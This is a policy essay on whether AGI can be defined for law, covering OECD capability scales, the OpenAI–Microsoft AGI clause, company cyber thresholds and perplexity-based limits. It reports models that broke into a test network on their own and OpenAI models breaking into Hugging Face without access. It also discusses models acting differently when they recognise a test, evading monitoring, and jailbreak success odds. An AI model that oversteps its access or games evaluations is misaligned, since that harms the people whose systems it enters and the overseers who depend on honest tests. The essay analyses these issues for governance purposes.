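The Act allows harmonised standards for GPAI models. Until they exist, providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. But CEN and CENELEC have adopted the international vocabulary, and the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), appeared in June 2023. Europe therefore has a standard definition of AGI, but the Act doesn't use it. The Act instead defines a GPAI model, for which there is no standard test. A company's duties depend on the Act's wording, not on the standard's definition of AGI.

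### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has come closer than the standards bodies to measuring general ability. It published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The team drew on the OECD's experience with PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds.

The indicators rate AI on nine human abilities instead of on tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons: a modern economy contains thousands of distinct tasks, and a single task usually needs several abilities. Rating abilities avoids having to decide whether translation, for example, is one task or many. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving documents in a web search, and Level 5 means AI can reproduce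 every aspect of the human ability.

The ratings in OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | What AI could do at that level | Leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Understand and produce text and speech in many languages | Large language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recall past encounters and detect basic emotions | Language models; social robots |
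| Problem solving | 2 | Solve complex professional problems stated in a field's usual terms | Symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules |
| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable results well outside the training data | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitor its own understanding when the material is familiar | Language models; AI agents |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Apply stored knowledge to new situations, without learning in real time | Language models |
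| Vision | 3 | Cope with modest changes in lighting and in an object's appearance | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied objects in controlled, fairly uncluttered places | Industrial robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Do short, well-defined jobs in mostly static surroundings | Delivery robots; industrial automation |

No single machine had all nine scores. The OECD rates the best type of system on each scale, and a language model would have done worse on some of them. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at only Level 1 for problem solving, one level below symbolic AI, because they were brittle and made things up. It puts them at Level 2 for creativity, where AlphaZero reached Level 3. Systems with the same score can also be very different. Language models and Sony's robot dog AIBO both reached Level 2 for social interaction, the models because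 of their memory for conversation and the dog partly because it has a body.

The OECD suggests that Level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. If nine specialised machines each reached Level 5 on a different scale, the table would show Level 5 on every scale, though none of the machines would be general. A legislature that wanted to use the benchmark would have to require a single system to reach Level 5 on all nine scales.

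The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't represent the organisation's official views, describes one version of AGI in which AI systems score 5 on all nine scales. Its version of superintelligence scores above 5 on seven scales and exactly 5 on manipulation and robotic intelligence. The paper also describes a future in which AI reaches human level on the same seven scales but only Level 4 on those two. Such AI would fall short of AGI on the OECD's scales because of its physical skills, which DeepMind's levels and the Hendrycks battery mostly leave out.

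### How experts assign a level

The experts used formal tests where they could, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. Researchers have tested vision and language for decades but have few tests for social interaction and creativity, so ratings of those two abilities depend heavily on judgment. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

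The OECD gives two different rules for reaching a level. It requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably, but in its chapter on method it describes a system at a given level as able to reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that point. The language rating depends on which rule applies. Language models fell short of Level 3 because they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along. The experts still put them at that level because they had most of the other abilities it describes. Under the "all aspects" rule, they would have stayed at Level 2. This inconsistency is tolerable in a trial version of a policy tool, but a company whose legal duties began at Level 3 would challenge it in court.

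The scales are also inconsistent about invented facts. These disappear only at Level 5 of the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help to prevent them, appears at Level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD recognises the inconsistency and may harmonise the scales later.

The levels only show order of difficulty, so Level 3 does not mean three-fifths of human ability, and the step from 3 to 4 might take one year or twenty. The average of the nine ratings, about 2.4, therefore has no useful meaning. The experts put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what it had not achieved on the upper ones, so ratings of 2 and 3 followed partly from how they built the scales.

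### Ratings from 2024

The OECD planned to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026. In February, Hobbs and colleagues were still using the scores from late 2024, and in June the web page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project showed no new edition. The page did list *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a study published in May that compares AI's abilities with those each occupation requires. An occupation is more exposed when the gap is smaller. Current AI comes closest to having the abilities required for routine information processing and administrative work.

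When the experts rated problem solving in 2024, they had an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and they judged it too brittle for Level 3. An OpenAI model has since produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The ratings describe AI as it was in 2024, so they are a poor guide to what it can do in December 2026 and poor evidence that AGI is distant. The scales remain more useful because they describe human abilities, which change slowly, and can be applied to newer systems.

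### Model M on three scales

The OECD rates the state of the art rather than individual products, so M would have no official rating. M's description is still detailed enough to rate it roughly on three of the scales.

| Scale | M's likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 3 or higher in its strong fields | It solves hard problems described in ordinary language; its reliability in other fields is unknown |
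| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | It applies what it knows to new problems, but Level 4 requires learning through experience |
| Manipulation | No rating yet | M is a model without a body, so someone would have to connect it to a robot and test the combination |

An imaginary robot that can load a dishwasher in any kitchen but can't do algebra would have nearly the opposite profile to M. Neither is an AGI, so a yes-or-no label would put them in the same class. But an official responsible for bank security would worry about M, while one responsible for home safety would want to know more about the robot.

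A profile also shows which limits a new version no longer has. If M's developer enabled the next version to learn on the job, its memory rating could rise from 3 to 4 while its other ratings stayed the same. The new version might still not be AGI, but it could learn one company's network over months, and officials would have good reason to reassess it. Hobbs and colleagues include possible futures called "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", and either name would fit the present version of M.

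None of the nine scales measures hacking, which is a serious gap in the profile. Skill at cyberattacks draws on problem solving, creativity and probably metacognition, but two models with identical ratings could still differ greatly in how well they break into networks. The OECD designed the indicators mainly to study work and education. It suggests they could also help identify levels of ability that raise safety concerns, but a regulator worried about M would learn far more from a direct cyber test like the one American officials keep secret.

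### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review of AI risks, uses general-purpose AI instead of AGI to define its subject. It means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A large international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio writes the report, with the backing of some 30 governments. The second update, published that November, applies "general-purpose AI" to both "models and systems", so readers don't have to decide whether a finding concerns the trained model or a product built on it, a breadth that suits a review of evidence better than it would suit a statute.

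The glossary of the first full edition, published in January 2025, defined AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition made AGI a possible later stage of the technology, whereas the edition's review of current risks covered systems that people were already using.

The 2026 edition groups those risks by how harm occurs. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists the three groups as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as lost jobs and concentrated power. If a criminal used M to attack a hospital, that would be malicious use, whereas M deleting the hospital's records by mistake would be a malfunction. Neither classification depends on how close M is to human intelligence.

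The 2026 edition also describes AI capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems do very well in some difficult fields yet fail at tasks that seem simpler, such as some kinds of counting. The same unevenness makes M hard to classify. Xavier also cites the report's evidence that models have improved a good deal without larger initial training runs. Compute thresholds can miss such improvements, which is a familiar weakness. The OECD's scales would reflect them if someone kept the ratings up to date.

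### Whether anyone is writing a standard for AGI

ISO, NIST, the engineering association IEEE and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, appear to have no public project to define AGI more precisely or to set a standard grade for general capability. Narrower work, such as on the security of AI agents, is easier to agree on and more useful to companies that sell products now. Committees also need consensus, and a standards body is unlikely to get researchers to agree on whether AGI requires lasting memory, which they have argued about for years.

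The OECD's plans come closest to filling the gap. In 2025 it proposed a monthly survey of experts on abilities that public tests don't cover, a workshop in 2026 to identify which levels on its scales most need new tests, and work on developing those tests from 2027. If that work goes ahead, governments could eventually have independent test results for abilities such as social interaction, for which they now rely on experts' opinions. They would still have to decide what a company must do when its model reaches a given level.

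## How AI companies define AGI in contracts and set capability thresholds

Companies have already had to decide what should happen when AI reaches a given level. For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies revised the arrangement more than once and abandoned it in April 2026. In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely much less on the term. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of specific abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which the policy requires specified safeguards.

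### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights unilaterally, and the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which doesn't specify what counts as "most" work.

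A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this from a December 2024 report in The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors.

This test suited the contract's purpose, because Microsoft would keep its rights at least until OpenAI could pay its investors what it had promised them. But it didn't measure intelligence. Suppose Model M could earn its developer $100 billion, and a competitor then released an equally good model for free. M's expected profits would collapse, and it would no longer count as AGI, even though M itself hadn't changed. Because the test concerned profits a system could generate, not profits already earned, the two companies might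 also have had to agree on a forecast.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Its new agreement with Microsoft also made less depend on that declaration. Microsoft's licence to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the leading systems at the time.

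The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, they removed the remaining link between AGI and payment.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
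| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI now makes those payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this wording to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also concludes that it is. The companies presented the new terms as clearer and more predictable, which is true of fixed dates. So Brockman's welcome to the AGI era that September had no effect under the contract.

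### What the expert panel could have settled

Two companies can settle a dispute over a vague term by agreeing in advance to accept a third party's verdict, even if neither can predict it. Commercial arbitrators routinely decide such disputes. The October 2025 announcement didn't include the names of the panel's members, the definition they would apply, or the strength of evidence required.

Without a clear test, the verdict can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose three of its five members judge AGI by paid work and two insist on lasting memory. They might find by three votes to two that M is AGI, and replacing one member could reverse the result. Such a reversal would have cost Microsoft or OpenAI money, a risk they could allow for when they negotiated the price. A developer facing prison under a statute couldn't do the same, and would need to know before training a model whether the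 law allowed it.

Under the announced terms, the panel would only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, as verification would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft. Regulation usually reverses the incentive, because a developer that takes on new duties when AGI arrives has no reason to declare it. If a law copied this arrangement, its panel would have very little to do unless someone other than the developer could start a review.

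The panel would still have been better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board, since independent experts could at least have rejected an implausible claim. But the companies never had to use it, so there is no evidence of how well such a panel works.

### Three company frameworks on cyberattacks

A capability threshold replaces the question of whether a model is generally intelligent with a question about one ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattack skill, High and Critical. As OpenAI applied the framework in August 2026, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the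 software's maker doesn't yet know about.

This wording is vague too, because "many" is not a specific number and security experts could disagree about whether a particular network is hardened. But they could probably agree to investigate by building a well-defended network and seeing whether the model gets in. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI requires lasting memory have no comparable experiment to run.

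The table compares OpenAI's framework with those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Threshold as applied in August 2026; procedures from April 2025 | September 2025 | May 2025 |
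| Cyber threshold | Critical: exploits for many hardened systems, or new attacks from start to finish | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None; cyber operations listed for further study |
| Evidence | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies where needed | Early-warning tests, with an alert level below the threshold | Tests and advice from experts |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for the thresholds it had |
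| What follows | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Stronger security, and a reasoned safety case before general release | No fixed safeguard for cyber |

DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. If criminals could already buy an equally good tool, a new model might add little harm and stay below DeepMind's threshold. It could still reach OpenAI's if it could break into hardened networks by itself. DeepMind's approach better fits the purpose of preventing harm, but its evaluators have to estimate who would misuse the model and what those people could have done without it.

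Anthropic's May 2025 policy set formal thresholds for automated AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This is a much narrower version of the economic definition of AGI, because it covers one junior job at one company rather than most of the economy, and Anthropic knows exactly what that job involves. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that relied more on regular risk reports.

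In all three documents, the company that built the model decides whether the model has reached a threshold. When revenue depended on the answer, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted an independent panel to decide. The public has at least as good a reason to want one when the answer determines how securely a company guards a model that can attack hospitals. The wording of the thresholds is public, though, unlike the wording of the NSA's benchmark.

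### How OpenAI reached its Critical rating

OpenAI tested Astra in August 2026, before releasing it, and announced that the model had done well enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability". OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It could act on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold without having to prove it. This is a sensible way to deal with a vague boundary, since doubt leads to more safeguards. A rule that required proof first would let a developer benefit from doing too little testing.

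The consequences of a Critical rating are less clear. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI was also responsible for writing that standard, so it would have to decide how much protection was enough for a model it wanted to release.

OpenAI then trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. In the company's own jailbreak tests for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors users across conversations to notice those who keep trying, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate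 isn't enough by itself.

### The December 2026 network tests

In December, the British government's AI Security Institute provided outside evidence on the rating. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute designed to test whether a model could find and use a way in by itself. The network's security had gone through a design review, and nobody had deliberately planted a weakness.

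GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute's control, failed every run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

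The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. If a law required 80% reliability, people could therefore still dispute whether the model met it. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to explain by luck.

The result bears mainly on the part of OpenAI's threshold about new attacks on hardened targets. Both Astra models found their own way through a network that professionals had tried to secure, which is good evidence for the Critical rating. But the threshold refers to targets in the plural, and Zero Energy is one network. No security team was watching it, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. A sceptic could argue that an unmonitored network is only partly hardened, and that an attack with a head start doesn't quite run from start to finish. These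 objections would matter more if OpenAI had to prove that its model was Critical, but they do little to show that anyone can safely rule that out.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, because criminals who stole the parameters could remove the safeguards too. However, the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could do with the public product.

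Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### What tests can miss

GPT-6 Astra did less well on FrontierCyber, a set of tests that uses real systems, than on Zero Energy, where it succeeded in every completed run. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). These percentages depend on how many hard challenges Irregular included. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" in its threshold, so 86 solved challenges could be enough or far too few.

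A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which affects tests of ability and tests of behaviour in different ways. A model can't fake a successful break-in, so a success on Zero Energy is good evidence of ability whether or not the model recognised the test. A low score gives a regulator weaker evidence than a high one, because the model might have held back or the testers might have given it poor tools.

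Good results in tests of behaviour are harder to trust than bad ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. The model could really have improved, or it could have learned to behave well whenever a situation looks artificial. Testers can make their simulations more realistic or compare the results with records of ordinary use, but neither method can completely rule out the second explanation.

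Another difficulty is that even a clear threshold for automated AI research can become harder to apply as models approach it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities involved are becoming harder to measure. A test of a one-hour programming task stops being useful once every leading model passes it, and a test of a month-long project takes far more time and money to build and mark.

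### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea of limiting general capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

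The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator takes a text that the model didn't see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The loss is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69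 for the second.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's measurements on its internal source code. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the loss for GPT-3.5 was about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

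Perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It can also detect gains from more efficient training methods, which compute thresholds miss. For this reason, a METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better guide than compute alone.

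But Altman and Brockman left most of the framework unwritten. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They said only that the first limit should reflect how well people can keep monitoring AI. The measure also doesn't match their aim very well. They want to limit AI relative to people, but people don't predict the next token of source code as a job, so there is no obvious human score to compare it with. No one could tell from a loss of 0.5 whether a model was slightly or vastly more capable than a person.

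*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and a score doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Perplexity also misses progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable however intelligent the reader is, so the last small improvements might be trivial or very important.

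A model with lower perplexity also isn't necessarily more accurate, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose Model A always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of only 51%. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 99% nine times out of ten and 1% the other time, so it is wrong a tenth of the time. B still has the lower perplexity, about 1.6 compared with almost 2 for A, because perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy.

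### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most important is that pretraining loss doesn't change when reinforcement learning makes a model more capable. Kaplan compared loss with a general capability score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index behind such scores, explains that it combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, allowing for how difficult each benchmark is. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica report these figures for OpenAI's models:

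| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Lower loss means better prediction, so a developer would cross the limit by going below it. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

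The same problem arises with Model M, because the reinforcement learning that takes it past California's compute threshold would not change its pretraining loss. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were basing their rules on larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other methods. A perplexity limit would repeat that mistake because it, too, would be tied to pretraining.

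Kaplan also argues that a company could make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter "z", which could still be extremely capable. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a "z" and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss, so the average rises by about 0.2. A developer could do this to stay within a limit, then restore the missing letter later. An inspector might notice such a crude trick, but subtler changes to the training data would be harder to detect.

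The remaining drawback is that a limit applied only to pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

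Larsen and colleagues still think that a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways to slow development, and that it could be part of a larger scheme. Kaplan suggests tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the outcome he most wants to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures, including the share of its AI research that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

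Outsiders will find that measure much harder to check than a perplexity score. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who could see this evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

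## Whether a framework can be applied without an agreed definition

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their contract when its AGI clause became awkward. People who have to obey a statute can't renegotiate it, so an undefined term is more dangerous in a law than in a contract. The danger depends on what the law does, since leaving "AGI" undefined causes little trouble when a law requests a report but a great deal when it creates a criminal offence.

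### Fair notice and vague criminal laws

American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal statute forbids, and that the statute must give police, prosecutors and juries at least minimal guidelines. The Supreme Court considers the guidelines more important. A ban on building AGI that doesn't define the term could fail both requirements. An engineer reading it couldn't tell whether a given model was illegal, and a prosecutor could choose a definition that covered an unpopular company's model but not a competitor's.

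A drug case comes close to this situation. Federal law prohibited distributing substances "substantially similar" to controlled ones, but scientists had reached no consensus on whether the defendants' substance was chemically analogous to a controlled drug. A court found the law unconstitutionally vague as applied to those defendants. In a trial over M, one expert could testify that it is AGI because it can do most desk jobs, and another that it isn't because it retains almost nothing.

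The doctrine has limits. Courts presume that an Act of Congress is valid, usually ask only whether it is vague on the facts before them, and interpret the law narrowly if that would save it. A judge might save an AGI ban by limiting it to systems that meet every serious definition. The ban would then be much clearer, but it would not cover M, and it probably would not cover any other existing model.

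Congress also couldn't rely on the argument that some future machine will obviously be AGI. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an entire clause for "hopeless indeterminacy", even though it accepted that some cases under the clause could be straightforward. The clause lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of conduct involving "a serious potential risk" of injury.

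In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a later case under the same drug law, the Supreme Court said that requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind eases concerns about vagueness. In an AGI ban, that requirement might protect too many people. An engineer who sincerely believes that AGI needs lasting memory doesn't know that M is AGI. If the ban required knowledge only of what M can do, the jury would still have to decide whether those abilities amount to AGI.

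The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to define offences clearly. British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but they can't strike it down, and it stays in force unless ministers or Parliament change it.

### Convenient definitions

A loosely defined term helps whoever applies it first, usually the developer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "conceptual arbitrage" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. When a goal is vague, developers settle the details to suit themselves, and outsiders may assume that a system does something it doesn't.

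In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that AI companies have strong reasons to declare that some near-future system qualifies as AGI. The companies have promised AGI within a few years, and part of their market value may rest on that promise.

Companies can also change the term they use. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman increasingly prefers to call OpenAI's goal "superintelligence", and that Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence" treats AGI as a stage on the way to something else. A law that covered whatever a developer called AGI would stop applying if the developer chose another name.

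Regulators can also disagree about M, because it meets some research definitions and not others. This would be unremarkable if they were applying different statutes, just as a medicine can be legal in one country and banned in another. It is much harder to defend when two offices apply the same statute, because M's legal status then depends on which office handles the case.

### Whether AGI marks a turning point

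Narayanan and Kapoor raise an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition. They argue that AI's properties and effects don't change abruptly at any point we could call AGI. A company's announcement that it has built AGI is therefore "not an actionable event" for policymakers.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion nobody could miss and which changed world politics almost at once. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office instead likens the bill's 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison may justify the severity of the sentence, but it draws attention to the weakness of the bill's definition. A physicist can tell a jury what makes something a nuclear weapon, and other physicists will agree, but there is no agreed definition of superintelligence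 for an expert to give.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread through the economy at a pace similar to that of electricity, computers and the internet, however capable it becomes. Those technologies took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. The paper also distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. An AI system may be able to run a laboratory, but it has no power over one until someone connects it.

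One paper divides definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a serious flaw in each. A definition based on economic effects describes the state of the world, so testing a system in isolation can't confirm that it qualifies. A definition based on humanlike inner workings depends on features that researchers struggle to observe. A definition based on test results encourages companies to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

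The argument is convincing about employment and growth, but less so about security. A criminal who uses M to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to wait for the hospital to retrain its staff. The distinction between capability and power has also weakened since 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without having been given access. The AI Security Institute's network tests also showed that models' hacking ability has improved very quickly. A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look sudden, but the people defending a network still have to cope with the difference between an attack that fails and one that succeeds.

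AGI still doesn't work as a trigger, since the jump was in hacking ability and officials could measure it without using the term. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they recommend early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, because either AGI or rapid self-improvement could occur without the other.

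Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to abandon AGI as a goal. One of their reasons is the "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word hides disagreement about what people are trying to build. Another is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's generality to postpone decisions about what it should do. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on unfamiliar problems. They say researchers should pursue many specific goals and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them.

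They doubt that a better definition would solve these problems. They argue that people adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also doubt that careful definitions could overcome the hype now surrounding the word.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" is about research, and only some of its argument carries over to law. Its warning about generality debt, the decisions put off by relying on a general term, does apply. A legislature that writes "AGI" into a statute leaves a court or regulator to decide later which abilities need control. The paper's preference for many goals is harder to transfer, because researchers can follow several ideas at once, whereas a court must decide whether the statute covers a particular system. Abandoning the goal in universities also would not stop companies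 from trying to build AGI.

### Open texture

Law could hardly function if every term needed an agreed test. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and employers must provide safe systems of work. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that general words have a core of clear cases, surrounded by others in which the meaning is uncertain. He called this "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought some uncertainty was unavoidable, because legislators can't foresee every case, and that it could be useful to leave a decision until someone knows the facts. The US Supreme Court has similarly said that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language", according to the Congressional Research Service.

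"Reasonable" has advantages that "AGI" lacks, though. Most jurors have driven a car or crossed a road, and courts have decided a huge number of negligence cases. Neither jurors nor courts have comparable experience of judging general intelligence. Even "reasonable" can be too vague for a criminal law, and courts have struck down a provision on that ground that made it illegal to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" rate for necessaries.

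The more important difference is that "vehicle" has clear real examples, while "AGI" has only imaginary ones. A machine that met every research definition would plainly be AGI, but nobody has built one. M and the other models that worry officials today are borderline cases. Open texture is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect wording, but it does little to help a judge decide whether the term covers M.

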